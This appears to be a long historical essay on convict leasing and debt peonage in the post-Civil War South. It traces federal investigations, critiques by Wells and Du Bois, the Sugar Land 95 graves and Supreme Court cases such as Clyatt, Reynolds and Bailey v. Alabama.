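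The newspaper, which also had a political aim, estimated that the chief state warden had gained about $40,000 from dealing in convicts. The committee could establish only the $2,700 he admitted. A representative from Muscogee County protested in the House against "slanders" of Georgia in the testimony, according to a page from Georgia Historic Newspapers.

As early as May 1870, a joint committee investigating Georgia's penitentiaries heard that men worked every Sunday without pay and that guards whipped women on the bare skin while the women worked on a railway. Henry McNeal Turner, a Black minister and legislator, asked the questions. The extracts in The Henry McNeal Turner Project's *Joint Committee to Investigate the Georgia Penitentiaries* (2017) come from a tract attacking Governor Rufus Bullock. An editor hostile to him chose which answers readers saw, though that does not make the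 answers false.

### The Justice Department's report

Federal officials investigated peonage across the South. Charles W. Russell, an Assistant Attorney General, worked on these cases for nearly two years before submitting his 25-page *Report on peonage* (Russell, 1908) to the Attorney General. Lafayette Hershaw, a Black lawyer in Washington, later quoted the report's main argument in *Peonage*.

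Russell thought the main support of peonage was the South's system of state labour laws. He saw little difference between a worker who stayed on a farm because his employer threatened to send him to the chain gang and one who stayed because the state would send him there whenever his employer asked. Russell was a federal official whose job was to convict individual employers, yet he put much of the blame on legislators.

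He would not estimate the number of peons. He wrote that finding several cases suggested there were others, but that anything more was speculation, as it would be for counterfeiting. In 1907 the department had 83 complaints pending, from every former slaveholding state except Missouri. These were allegations, and they came only from places where someone had dared to complain. Blackmon believes that officials and employers forced hundreds of thousands of people into labour between the Civil War and the Second World War. His figure includes convicts as well as peons and is based on records he describes as incomplete.

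Not all of Russell's superiors were eager for further investigation. In January 1908 Roosevelt wrote to the historian Albert Bushnell Hart about Mary Grace Quackenbos, a government lawyer who had investigated Southern plantations. The summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Albert Bushnell Hart* (1908) quotes him calling her judgement "hysterical and sentimental". He accepted that outrages were taking place, but thought that some laws could not be enforced in the South.

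### What Black critics argued

Black writers had been arguing against these systems for years. In 1893 Ida B. Wells published a pamphlet protesting the exclusion of Black Americans from the Chicago world's fair. In its introduction, Frederick Douglass blamed the exclusion on slavery's lasting influence on white opinion. In her chapter on convict leasing, Wells argued that white judges and juries gave poor, friendless Black defendants long sentences for petty crimes. She added that "every Negro so convicted is thereby disfranchised" (quoted in Picturing Black History's *Convict Leasing After Slavery*).

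Wells's point about voting helps explain why officials might want convictions even in states where leases earned little. But convictions alone could not have kept most Black men from the polls, and Southern states soon relied much more on poll taxes and literacy tests.

In his 1901 essay *The Spawn of Slavery*, W. E. B. Du Bois argued that convict leasing weakened respect for the law. Under slavery, masters had punished most offences by slaves themselves, so freed people had little experience of courts. The first thing many saw courts do was send Black people to forced labour for profit. Du Bois argued that they therefore came to see punishment as another form of white oppression, and pitied the criminal instead of condemning him. He also thought the camps trained criminals by mixing children with hardened adults. The Georgia narrator likewise said that most of what he learned from the convicts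 was evil. Du Bois's claim about what freed people thought is plausible, but he had no survey to support it.

In 1907 Mary Church Terrell took the case to British readers in a London magazine. According to excerpts at the Archives of Women's Political Communication, she quoted a writer who accepted that the prisoners in Georgia's misdemeanour camps had broken the law and deserved punishment, but objected that the state made them helpless and then left them to "men who have no mercy". She also cited Emory Speer, a federal judge in Georgia who attacked chain gangs as a violation of the Thirteenth Amendment. Speer was a useful witness because white readers could not easily dismiss a Southern judge as a campaigner.

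The novelist Charles Chesnutt gave more weight to habit. In an essay at the Charles W. Chesnutt Archive, he argued that some form of slavery survived partly because social customs continue, and that the other causes were greed and the workers' poverty. Russell blamed the laws, but if Chesnutt was right, repealing them would not be enough.

### Escape, protest and mutiny

Some of the best evidence that prisoners resisted is what camp officials did to prevent it. At two Georgia companies, legislators found convicts wearing anklets with three-inch spikes that would trip them if they ran. The 1908 committee condemned similar devices that guards riveted on and left in place day and night. Prisoners also wrote to state officials, stole from lessees and organised mutinies.

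Prisoners who openly defied a warden could be killed. At the Durham mines a white prisoner refused to work and drew a razor when the warden tried to whip him. The warden shot him dead, although 25 armed guards were standing by, and said he did it to keep his authority. A former guard swore that the prisoner had been standing still with his hands over his eyes. Two grand juries declined to indict the warden, but the committee called the killing unlawful. In another case, according to a lessee, a warden sent a prisoner who had killed several men to bring in a mutineer. The prisoner killed the mutineer with a pick that night.

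Prisoners sometimes protested together. At one camp, twelve convicts told visiting legislators that a small Black boy was being beaten every day. The camp's official reports showed two whippings in three months.

Quieter resistance is harder to identify because the records do not show whether men worked slowly on purpose or from exhaustion. Men whipped for "idleness" may have been slowing down deliberately, as many slaves had. The Georgia committee did not think so, because it could not believe that men would keep missing a fair task when they knew they would be whipped.

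### The graves at Sugar Land

In February 2018 builders working on a school in Sugar Land, Texas, uncovered human bones. Archaeologists found the graves of 95 people, all but one of them apparently men, on land that had belonged to Littleberry Ellis, a sugar planter who leased convicts. The final report on the excavation concluded that the 95 had probably worked and died at the Bullhead convict labour camp between 1879 and 1909, according to ABC13's *New research unveils horrific history of Sugar Land 95* (2020).

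When archaeologists announced the find, they estimated that the dead were about 14 to 70 years old and described signs of heavy, repetitive labour. A research summary on the website of QIAGEN, a company that sells DNA-testing products, lists gunshot wounds, broken bones, skull injuries and bone infections. Some of the injuries occurred before death and others around the time of death.

The skeletal injuries cannot all be attributed to the camp. A man who died there at fifty in 1890 had been born into a slaveholding society and could have broken a bone decades before his arrest. A bullet wound is consistent with a guard shooting at a runaway, but it does not show who fired or why. Many other harms leave no mark on a skeleton, since a whipping may damage only skin and muscle, and pneumonia or heatstroke can kill too fast to affect the bones.

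The graves are also a check on the written records. The genealogist Helen Graham compiled a list of 72 convicts who might be among the dead, 23 fewer than the number of people buried there, according to KUT (2023). The state may have failed to record some deaths, or the records may be somewhere she had not yet searched. A count based only on her list would have missed about a quarter of the dead at this camp.

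By May 2022 Graham had traced living descendants of three of the 72. She could not tell those families which grave was their relative's, according to KUT's *Can descendants of the Sugar Land 95 be found?* (2023), because nothing connected a name on the list to a particular skeleton. The researchers needed DNA to make that connection. Several people who had worked on the excavation had formed a non-profit, the Principal Research Group, and received a state permit for the DNA studies in September 2019. The school district, Fort Bend ISD, did not fund their work and describes them on its website as volunteers.

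Meradeth Snow, the DNA scientist who took over the work, says the first laboratory had no data after five years. In ISHI News' *The Sugar Land 95*, she recalls that the group first sent her a single tooth as a test. Her team compares DNA from the bones with profiles that living people have added to a genealogy database. Forensic's *One Year In, Team has Tentative Identities for Some Sugar Land 95* reports that the samples contain only trillionths of a gram of DNA but have yielded 73 to 99 per cent of the more than 10,000 genetic markers the team looks for.

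Each person tested had between 4 and 45 matches, typically with fourth-degree relatives such as great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6 per cent of their ancestor's DNA. Genealogists build family trees from the matches and look for a man who could have been in a Texas prison at the right time. The team has tentatively identified the people it has data on. In the conference paper *Sugar Land 95*, Hofland (2025) also treats the cemetery as a test of whether the method works on old and degraded remains.

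Results depend on who has taken a DNA test. Community Impact's *Researchers seek Sugar Land 95 descendants to aid in identification efforts* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the group was still asking families with deep Texas roots for samples. Later that month officials unveiled a historical marker at the cemetery, after years of advocacy by the local historians Reginald and Marilyn Moore. According to Community Impact's *Sugar Land 95 site receives historical marker* (2025), the organisers wanted $4.5 million for a memorial, more DNA research and community programmes. In December the county approved $1.5 million for the memorial.

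## Debt peonage and the criminal surety

A Georgia worker learned from the plantation's storekeeper that he owed $165, and his employer locked him up over the debt. To hold a worker this way, an employer needed a debt the worker could not pay and a way to stop him from leaving until he paid. Keeping the account was mostly lawful, but forcing the worker to stay had been a federal crime since 1867. Federal officials rarely sent anyone to prison for it.

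### How the account worked

A sharecropper's debt changed each year by a simple rule:

next year's debt = this year's debt + interest + new advances − earnings credited

The landlord or merchant set the interest rate and the price of the goods he advanced. At harvest he often also decided what the crop was worth and which expenses to deduct before crediting the cropper's share. The cropper could ask for fewer goods, but not many fewer if his family was to eat. His debt fell only in years when his credited earnings exceeded the year's interest and advances combined.

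In a hypothetical example, a cropper starts out owing $50 at 20 per cent interest. Every year he buys goods on credit from the landlord's store for $110. The same goods would cost $90 in cash elsewhere, but he has no cash.

| Year | Debt at start | Interest | Advances | Earnings credited | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $10 | $110 | $120 | $50 |
| 2 | $50 | $10 | $110 | $105 | $65 |
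| 3 | $65 | $13 | $110 | $123 | $65 |

The third crop is his best, but the debt stays at $65 because the interest has grown too. If the store had charged him $90, the same three crops would have left him owing $30 after the first year and $21 after the second, and the landlord would have owed him $7.80 after the third. The landlord did not have to falsify anything to keep him in debt, though a dishonest landlord could also credit him with less cotton.

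None of this physically kept the cropper on the farm. He could move away in January and leave the landlord to sue him for $65, which was hardly worth doing when the cropper owned nothing. The debt kept him there only if the landlord could have him arrested, brought back or locked up.

### From New Mexico to the Peonage Act

Peonage was originally a system of labour in New Mexico, which the United States took from Mexico in 1848. Thomas Goode Jones, a federal judge and former governor of Alabama, described it in *Peonage Cases* (1903) for a grand jury that had asked him what the crime consisted of. Jones explained that a labourer took an advance from a master and agreed to work for a fixed term. Unlike a slave, he kept his civil and political rights, and his children did not become peons.

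At first a peon could leave whenever he repaid what he owed. A new employer could lend him the money, and he then owed that employer his labour. The master could also sell the rest of the term to anyone who would take over the debt. Later laws bound both sides more tightly, and a judge would end the contract early only for a good reason, such as serious injury or accounts too muddled for the servant to understand. If a servant refused to work and could not pay, the court could order the sheriff to hire him out to the highest bidder.

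After the Thirteenth Amendment, judges in New Mexico freed any peon who petitioned them. Many of those freed went back to masters who would feed and clothe them, and army officers went on returning Native Americans to forced labour. Congress responded with the Peonage Act of 2 March 1867. It cancelled every law or custom, in New Mexico or "any other Territory or State", that enforced labour to pay off a debt. The Act also made it a crime to hold or arrest anyone in "a condition of peonage", or to return anyone to it. A convicted employer faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, one to five years in prison, or both. Congress later removed the minimums, which left judges free to impose a token fine.

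The Act did not forbid debt, or even an agreement to pay a debt by working. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained that a debtor who can stop working and face only a lawsuit for damages is a free worker, while one kept at work by law or force is a peon. If the cropper in the table had left, his landlord could have sued him for the $65 without breaking the Act, but sending a constable to bring him back to the fields would have been a federal crime, even if the debt was genuine.

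Jones reasoned that even a signed agreement to work under compulsion became involuntary as soon as the worker wanted to leave. Trieber, a federal judge in Arkansas, likewise ruled in 1905 that it was "wholly immaterial" whether the worker had signed voluntarily. Jones also rejected the usual test of whether a threat would overcome a reasonably firm person. He told the jurors to consider the actual people involved and how unequal they were, since not everyone is equally brave.

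Other judges had doubted that the Act applied in the South at all. In 1899 a federal court dismissed it as "inapplicable in Georgia" (*United States v. Eberhart*, reproduced by Counsel Stack). The judge pointed out that a New Mexican peon had entered his contract freely, and he thought a restraint of liberty did not become peonage just because someone called it that. On this view the Act did not cover an employer who seized a man without a contract.

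### The Alabama cases of 1903

The grand jury that Jones advised sat in Montgomery, where federal officials were collecting evidence against rural landowners. The National Archives' *Affidavit of Pat Hill*, dated 12 May 1903, is one of the sworn statements from that investigation. Hill was a Black worker whose captors had tied him up, beaten him and forced him to work. In June the US attorney in Montgomery, Warren Reese, reported on the cases in Washington. According to the Ann Arbor Argus-Democrat's *Peonage Quite Common*, officials said that peonage was rare near cities but common in thinly settled areas.

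By the end of June the grand jury had returned 99 indictments, according to a cable in New Zealand's Wairarapa Daily Times (*Latest Cable News*, 1903). The cable reported allegations that planters had paid black people's fines for invented offences and then taken them away as slaves. Jones mentioned only "about a score of offenders" in two localities, so many of the employers must have faced several indictments each.

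In July, a landowner named Fletcher Turner was tried for holding a young Black man, Glennie Helms. The Millen News' *Sold into Slavery* (1903) reported the prosecution's case that officers had arrested Black men, tied them with ropes and sold them to a farmer. It also reported the testimony of a retired merchant from Columbus, Georgia, who said that Helms's father had hired him to buy his son's release, and that it had cost a little over $40. Together with the testimony about the sale, this payment suggests that Turner had a price for Helms, as a slaveholder would have. The payment alone proves little, because a creditor would also have released Helms for the amount of a debt.

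Jones defined peonage broadly for the grand jury. An employer was guilty if he brought someone before a magistrate and let that person believe, falsely, that the court had convicted him. A magistrate was guilty if he corruptly convicted people so that a friend could get their labour, but not if he made an honest mistake. Anyone who falsely accused a person in order to hire him as a convict broke a separate law, which applied even without a debt, against carrying people off into involuntary servitude.

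But Jones made an exception for the criminal surety who had paid a worker's fine. If a court had lawfully convicted the worker, and he signed the labour contract in open court with the judge's written approval, the surety could restrain him and call on the state to make him work. An employer who risked prison for holding a man after a sham trial could therefore hold him legally for the same sum after a real one. The surety could not add later advances to the debt or pass him on to someone else without the worker's consent.

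The prosecutions seemed successful at first, and a newspaper article of 26 July, listed by the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The passing of peonage* (1903), supported the guilty verdicts. But the jury in Turner's trial failed to agree, and he later pleaded guilty and paid a fine. John Pace, the best-known defendant, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years, but he stayed free during his appeal, and Roosevelt pardoned him in 1906.

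In *United States v. McClellan*, a case at Savannah, the defendants included the sheriff of the county where the worker had been seized. Members of Congress helped the defence, according to *Negro Peonage and the Thirteenth Amendment* (1904), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*. The judge nevertheless upheld the Act, and the question of its validity soon reached the Supreme Court.

### Clyatt v. United States

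In February 1901 Samuel Clyatt, a partner in a Georgia firm, went to Levy County, Florida, with another man to find two Black workers, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley. He had them arrested on larceny warrants from a Georgia magistrate and took them back to Georgia by force to work off a debt he said they owed. A federal jury in Florida convicted him under the Peonage Act, and the judge sentenced him to four years' hard labour.

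Senator Augustus Bacon of Georgia represented Clyatt in the Supreme Court. Attorney General William Moody argued for the government and warned that enforcement of the Act was practically paralysed. In March 1905 the Court accepted Moody's legal argument. Justice David Brewer wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment forbids slavery and involuntary servitude whoever imposes them, so Congress could punish private employers directly, in any state, whether or not state law supported them.

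The Court then overturned the conviction because the indictment charged Clyatt only with "returning" Gordon and Ridley to peonage. The Act treated holding someone in peonage, arresting him and returning him to it as separate crimes. Brewer held that nobody can be returned to a condition he was never in, and found no evidence that the two men had been peons before they left Georgia, or had even worked for Clyatt. He accepted that there was "abundant testimony" that the larceny charge was an excuse for making them work off a debt, so a charge of arresting them for that purpose would have fitted the evidence much better.

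Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought it was "going very far" to take the case from the jury when Clyatt's lawyers had never asked the trial judge to do so and the evidence disclosed "barbarities of the worst kind". Brewer's rule is normally a good one, because a defendant should be able to answer the charge he faces, but here it helped a man who had crossed a state line to recapture two workers. The Court sent the case back for a new trial.

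Brewer also wrote that the "basal fact" of peonage is indebtedness. This was a fair description of the New Mexican system, and it did not help Clyatt, who had claimed a debt. It later became a serious obstacle for prosecutors in cases against employers who had not claimed one.

### Ed Rivers and his sureties

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered the arrangement that Jones had allowed. The case arose in Monroe County, Alabama, where a court convicted Ed Rivers of petty theft in May 1910.

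1. The court fined Rivers $15 and added $43.75 in costs, for a total of $58.75.
2. J. A. Reynolds became his surety and paid the whole sum to the state.
3. On 4 May Rivers put his mark on a contract to work on Reynolds's plantation for nine months and 24 days at $6 a month, with food, lodging and clothes.
4. He worked until 6 June and then refused to go on. Reynolds had him arrested for breaking the contract.
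5. A court convicted him again, fined him one cent and added $87.05 in costs.
6. G. W. Broughton became his new surety, and Rivers signed a contract to work for him for 14 months and 15 days at the same rate.

The sums are right. At $6 a month, $58.75 takes nine months and 24 days to work off, and $87.06 takes 14 months and 15 days. Later in the opinion Justice William Day gave the second set of costs as $87.75 and the term as 14 months and 17 days, but working off that amount would take almost 14 months and 19 days. The first version is probably correct.

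Rivers was fined one cent for breaking his surety contract with Reynolds. Alabama law required the fine to be at least as much as the surety had lost, and left the amount of the loss to the jury, so the jurors evidently thought that Reynolds had lost next to nothing when Rivers left. Rivers still owed more than a year's work to cover the cost of convicting him.

Rivers would have served far less time if no surety had paid his fine and costs. Under the Alabama code, a man who could not pay a fine of up to $20 did ten days of hard labour for the county, then worked off the costs at 75 cents a day. Rivers's costs would have taken another 58 days. Broughton's contract with another worker, E. W. Fields, was similar.

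| | Ed Rivers | E. W. Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Petty theft | Selling mortgaged property |
| Fine and costs | $58.75 | $119.70 |
| Hard labour for the county | Up to 68 days | About 113 days |
| Contract with the surety | 9 months 24 days | 19 months 29 days |

The sureties' terms were longer mainly because sureties credited about 20 cents plus board for a day's work, while the county credited 75 cents. Rivers was in the same position as the sharecropper in the invented account, except that the court added the new charges and his wage could not rise with the harvest.

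Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a separate opinion that people signed such contracts because "impulsive people with little intelligence or foresight" would accept anything that relieved their present trouble. But signing may also have been a reasonable choice. Hard labour for an Alabama county could mean working in a coal mine, and John Clarke, the miner convicted in Jefferson County in 1903, had died after 33 days in one. Rivers's contract specified that the work must not be "dangerous in its character", and he may have preferred ten months on a farm to ten weeks in a mine.

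Alabama's attorney general joined in defending the two employers. He relied on the punishment exception, arguing that the surety had merely taken over the state's right to make a convict work. On this view, Rivers owed Reynolds no debt, and without a debt there was no peonage. In support, he argued that a convict could not free himself by paying his surety. If so, Rivers was worse off than a peon in early New Mexico, who could end his service by paying his debt.

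Day rejected the argument. The state could make Rivers work as a punishment, or fine him and make him work off the fine for its own benefit. But Reynolds had already paid the state. A private contract, rather than a sentence, set the length, wage and kind of work, so the punishment exception did not cover them. Rivers was working to repay Reynolds under threat of arrest, which made the labour compulsory. Day described a convict in this position as "chained to an ever-turning wheel of servitude", because each broken contract could lead to another.

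Day wrote that the Court had to judge Alabama's system by its "operation and effect", much as General Terry had judged Virginia's vagrancy act in 1866. This test addressed the disguise that Hershaw had warned about when he compared legislators who wanted forced labour to counterfeiters, who have to make false money look as genuine as possible.

Holmes agreed with the result but thought a state could make it a crime to break a reasonable labour contract. He objected that each contract was longer than the last, which he thought the lawmakers must have intended. His view would have allowed a state to jail Rivers for quitting, as long as it did not send him back to a new surety on worse terms.

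After the ruling, Alabama could no longer let a private surety hold a man like Rivers, but it could still sentence him to hard labour and hire him out itself. Its counties went on leasing prisoners for more than a decade.

### Fines after Reynolds

Employers continued to get workers by paying their fines. In the spring of 1920, Atlanta police arrested a Black man named Gus Chapman for loitering. According to Bunk's *What a Series of Killings in Rural Georgia Revealed*, he could not pay his five-dollar fine and ended up on John S. Williams's plantation in Jasper County. He escaped, and the following January he told two agents at the federal building in Atlanta what had happened.

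On 18 February 1921 two federal agents, George Brown and A. J. Wismer, went to Williams's plantation and talked to several of the Black workers there, according to American Heritage. They left without arresting anyone, so the workers they had questioned remained with the man they were investigating. Over the next weeks Williams had eleven of his workers killed so that they could not testify. A Georgia jury convicted him of murder. No one can know whether a quick peonage charge would have prevented the killings.

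Some peonage cases did end in prison. James Pigott, a Louisiana planter, pleaded guilty to chaining three Black men, who owed him money, to trees, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months. Pigott said planters everywhere did such things and asked why he should go to jail. Time remarked that Southern planters could privately sympathise with him. His case was easy to prosecute because he had admitted both that the men owed him money and that he had chained them.

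### The Peacher case

An employer could use a false arrest to force people to work without claiming that they owed a debt. In 1936, during a strike of cotton workers in eastern Arkansas, Paul Peacher, the town marshal of Earle, arrested a group of Black men for vagrancy. A local court convicted them, and Peacher put them to work on his own land. A white preacher from Memphis secretly visited the prisoners and reported the case to the US Attorney General, whom he knew through a college connection. After a national scandal, the governor of Arkansas released the men.

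These men owed Peacher nothing, so the Peonage Act did not apply. Prosecutors instead charged him under a seldom-used 1866 law against carrying people off into slavery or involuntary servitude. Jones had recommended using the same law against false accusers in 1903.

At the trial the all-white jury at first declined to give a verdict. The judge, John Martineau, refused to accept this. He told the jurors that "every circumstance points to the guilt of this man" and that the practice in Arkansas "ought to be stopped", and on the second attempt they found Peacher guilty, as WKNO FM (2024) recounts. The conviction of a marshal who had used his office to enslave people was remarkable for the time, but Martineau only fined him $3,500 and suspended his two-year prison sentence.

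### Biddle's Circular 3591

On 12 December 1941 Attorney General Francis Biddle sent every US attorney new instructions on forced labour in the Office of the Attorney General's *Circular No. 3591* (1941). He wrote that the department's files contained numerous peonage complaints marked "prosecution declined", and that the main reason given was the absence of a debt. Prosecutors had been applying the definition in *Clyatt* and had rarely considered the other laws available.

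Biddle told them to build their cases on involuntary servitude and slavery, "disregarding entirely the element of debt". They should charge peonage as well if an employer had used a debt to frighten a worker, but as a separate count. He listed what would now justify prosecution:

- taking or luring someone away to hold him in involuntary servitude;
- using force, fraud or threats to keep him in a job;
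- threatening to have him prosecuted if he left, even under a valid law;
- accusing him falsely of a crime in order to hire him as a convict.

Sheriffs and judges who took part could also be charged, and kind treatment was no defence. Biddle declared contracts with a surety to work off a bond "positively null and void", a point *Reynolds* had established 27 years earlier.

Little of this was new law. The item on false accusation repeats Jones's advice of 1903 almost word for word, and the statute behind it was older than the Peonage Act, so the absence of a debt was a poor reason to refuse so many cases. Some US attorneys may have sincerely believed that forced labour without a debt was a matter for the states, as the Georgia judge had in 1899. Others had to win over local juries and work with local sheriffs, and "no debt" was a convenient reason to close a case.

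Biddle apparently did not trust the local offices to change by themselves. He required all new complaints to go first to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Section in Washington, and US attorneys could not start an investigation or seek an indictment without its approval. The section had grown out of a unit that Attorney General Frank Murphy created in February 1939, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *AG Biddle Directs U.S. Attorneys to Pursue Cases of Involuntary Servitude*. Central control made it harder for local prosecutors to ignore complaints, but eager prosecutors had to wait for permission.

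Biddle issued the circular five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which suggests that the war also influenced him, since enemy propagandists could point to forced labour in the South. The circular does not mention the war.

Biddle also wanted prosecutors to warn magistrates and sheriffs in states that still enforced labour contracts through the criminal law. He wrote that officials who applied such laws could now face federal charges because the laws violated the Thirteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court had struck down Alabama's false-pretences law on that ground thirty years earlier, in *Bailey v. Alabama*.

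## Bailey v. Alabama and the crime of quitting

Southern state constitutions barred imprisonment for debt, so a planter whose field hand left in February owing fifteen dollars could only sue him, which was rarely worth doing. In *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor in the Constitutional Law*, Pope (2010) describes how legislators got around the ban by making it a crime to obtain an advance on wages through a fraudulent promise to work.

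### How leaving became evidence of fraud

Alabama's version covered a worker who signed a written contract, took money or goods from the employer and then, without just cause and without repaying, failed to do the work. He was guilty only if he had meant to injure or defraud the employer. In 1892 the state's supreme court held that prosecutors had to prove this intent with evidence and that jurors could not simply assume it. Such evidence was hard to find, because a swindler and an honest man who changed his mind would both sign, take the money and leave, differing only in what they intended when they signed.

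Legislators removed the difficulty of proving intent with amendments in 1903 and 1907. Leaving without just cause and without repaying the advance became prima facie evidence of intent to defraud. This evidence was very hard to rebut, because Alabama's courts did not let the accused testify about his own "uncommunicated motives, purpose or intention".

Suppose a man signs a contract and takes an advance in December, intending to stay the year, but leaves in February because a neighbour offers him three dollars a month more. Better pay elsewhere is not "just cause" under his contract. The prosecutor proves the contract, the advance and the departure. The man may tell the jury when he left and what he said to the foreman, but not that he had meant to stay, unless he told somebody his plans in December.

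Workers could have much better reasons than that for leaving. In a North Carolina case under a similar law, whose presumption dated from 1905, the employer had seized the worker's hog, farming tools, flour and meat for his debt, without having a mortgage on any of them. The worker testified that he moved off the land to support his family.

### Alonzo Bailey's fifteen dollars

According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama*, Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, signed a contract on 26 December 1907 with the Riverside Company, which ran a farm in Montgomery County. Bailey took $15 in advance and agreed to work for a year at $12 a month, according to Justice Robert Jackson's summary of the contract in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Each month the company would pay him $10.75 and keep $1.25 towards the debt.

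At $1.25 a month, Bailey would finish repaying the $15 only when his twelve-month contract ended. If he left earlier without just cause, he risked prosecution unless he could repay the balance in cash. He quit after a month and a few days, still owing about $13.75, which was more than another month's wages.

His case went through the courts twice.

1. After a preliminary hearing before a justice of the peace, Bailey was in custody awaiting trial. His lawyer asked the Montgomery City Court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone whom officials are holding unlawfully. The judge refused.
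2. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the refusal and the statute.
3. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Alabama* (1908), decided on 21 December, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled against Bailey because he had appealed before any trial. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented.
4. Alabama then tried and convicted him. The court fined him $30, twice the advance. He could not pay, so he owed 20 days of hard labour for the fine and another 116 days for the costs.
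5. The Alabama Supreme Court affirmed the conviction, and Bailey's lawyers went back to Washington.

Court costs accounted for 116 of the 136 days, much as fees had accounted for most of John Clarke's sentence. A worker thinking of quitting had more to fear from the court costs than from the fine.

Bailey needed help to fight his case. His wife found him a young Montgomery lawyer, Edward Watts. The city court judge, William Thomas, had doubts about the statute and wanted a test case. Thomas denied the petition because Alabama precedent bound him, but he and his former law partner, Fred Ball, then helped Watts appeal the ruling. Booker T. Washington, the head of the Tuskegee Institute and the best-known Black leader of the time, secretly gave money and introductions. In 1888, according to American Heritage, he had described Black sharecroppers as "held in a kind of slavery". Judge Jones, who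 had instructed the Montgomery grand jury on peonage in 1903, wrote a brief and kept President Roosevelt informed in confidence. Attorney General Charles Bonaparte filed a brief in the first appeal, and the Taft administration supported Bailey in the second.

Such extensive help was unusual for a dispute over $15. That is why the statute lasted several years before the Supreme Court ruled on it, and why the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many people stayed at work because they feared the law.

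### Pink Franklin

Between Bailey's two appeals the Supreme Court heard another case that began when a worker quit. Pink Franklin, a Black farm labourer in South Carolina, had taken part of his wages in advance and then left the farm. The farmer obtained a warrant from the local authorities. At three in the morning on 29 July 1907 two constables came to Franklin's house. One, Henry Valentine, went in, and Franklin shot him dead. Gunfire also wounded Franklin, his wife Patsy and the other constable. Franklin said the men had broken in without identifying themselves, but the prosecution said the doors were open and the constables had announced who they were.

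An all-white jury acquitted Patsy Franklin and convicted her husband of murder, and the judge sentenced him to hang. In *Franklin v. South Carolina*, decided on 31 May 1910, two Black lawyers, Jacob Moorer and John Adams, argued that the state chose jurors from a voter list that unlawfully excluded Black men. The justices unanimously rejected this argument because, on paper, the rules also let election officials pick Black men of good character. They left the labour-contract law in place. The governor commuted Franklin's sentence to life imprisonment on 30 December 1910, four days before the decision in Bailey's case. Franklin was paroled in 1919.

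In *Franklin*, the Court looked only at the wording of the jury rules. Seven months later, it ruled for Bailey after considering how a neutral-looking law worked in practice.

### Five votes to two

Summaries of the 1911 decision differ on the vote. Encyclopedia of Alabama gives 7–2, while Ballotpedia's *Bailey v. State of Alabama (1911)* gives 5–2, with Justices Day, Harlan, Hughes, McKenna and White in the majority and Holmes and Lurton dissenting.

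The smaller number is right. The U.S. Supreme Court's journal lists exactly those seven justices as present on 10 October 1910, ten days before the argument began. Some lists add Willis Van Devanter and Joseph Lamar to the majority, but they joined the Court only in January 1911 and had not heard the case. The error may also come from the first appeal, which Bailey lost 7–2 according to Ballotpedia's *Bailey v. State of Alabama (1908)*.

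### Hughes's reasoning

Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote the majority opinion, had taken his oath at that October sitting. He filled the seat of Justice Brewer, who had written the opinion in *Clyatt*.

1. A state may punish fraud, including fraud by a worker who takes an advance he never means to earn.
2. Alabama's presumption let a jury convict on proof that a man had made an agreement, taken money, stopped work without just cause and not repaid. Those facts establish a debt. They do not establish what he intended when he signed.
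3. The "natural and inevitable effect" of the law was therefore to expose people to conviction for failing to work off what they owed. A worker who understood this would stay.
4. The Thirteenth Amendment and the Peonage Act would not let a state make it a crime simply to quit while in debt.
5. "What the State may not do directly it may not do indirectly." A legislature cannot reach the forbidden result by writing a rule of evidence.

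Most of the dispute is over the third step. If juries had treated the presumption as a starting point and acquitted honest workers, the law would have been about fraud. The record of Bailey's trial favours Hughes. The only witness was the company's manager, who testified that Bailey had refused to keep working or to return the money. Nobody offered evidence about Bailey's state of mind in December 1907, and Bailey was not allowed to testify about it.

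The manager also testified, at the request of Bailey's lawyer and over the state's objection, that Bailey was Black. Hughes put this aside because nothing in the record showed that Alabama enforced the law by race. Pope thinks everyone involved knew that officials enforced such laws mainly against Black workers, but he defends the Court's approach because any worker can use a right that doesn't require proof of racial discrimination.

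### Why signing the contract did not settle it

Bailey had signed the contract voluntarily and accepted the money, so it is not obvious that servitude under it was "involuntary". Pope sets out two readings of the word, both older than the amendment. On the first, servitude is involuntary if the worker entered it against his will. On the second, it becomes involuntary when he wants to stop and someone prevents him.

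States covered by the Northwest Ordinance, the source of the Thirteenth Amendment's wording, had disagreed about whether a servant's earlier consent made forced service lawful. Illinois courts accepted long indentures if the servant had agreed to them, including a forty-year term in an 1843 case. In 1821 the Indiana Supreme Court freed Mary Clark, a Black woman who had agreed to serve for twenty years. The court reasoned that work done "under the eye of the master" and enforced against the servant's will would be as degrading as slavery, regardless of what she had signed.

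The Supreme Court leaned towards the Illinois view as late as 1897. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* it upheld federal laws under which marshals arrested deserting seamen and returned them to their ships. The majority worried that otherwise a sailor could walk off in a storm, but it rested the decision on the narrower ground that seafaring had always been an exception. Harlan dissented, arguing that if the law will enforce a person's agreement to servitude, he might as well be able to choose slavery.

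In *Clyatt* the justices took the Indiana view without giving reasons, which Hughes supplied in *Bailey*. He wrote that the amendment aimed "to make labor free" by ending the kind of control that lets one person force another to work for his benefit. If the wrong lies in that control, the worker's earlier consent does not remove it.

The obvious drawback is that a worker can no longer make a fully binding promise, and someone with no property may have nothing else to offer a lender. Congress knew this when it passed the Peonage Act. According to Pope, one senator admitted that the first thing a New Mexican labourer wanted was to get into debt to his master. Congress still banned both "voluntary" and involuntary peonage, because it thought the terms were always bad for the labourer and the system degraded everyone in it.

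### Holmes's dissent

Holmes started from the ordinary law of contract. Breaking a fair and lawful labour contract without excuse is wrong, and everyone agreed that the employer could sue for damages, which exist partly to make people keep their word. If Alabama adds a fine, Holmes wrote, "it simply intensifies the legal motive for doing right" and does not make the worker a slave. And if the state may impose a fine, it must be able to enforce it, which in practice means imprisoning people who don't pay. No single step in this argument obviously takes the worker from freedom into servitude.

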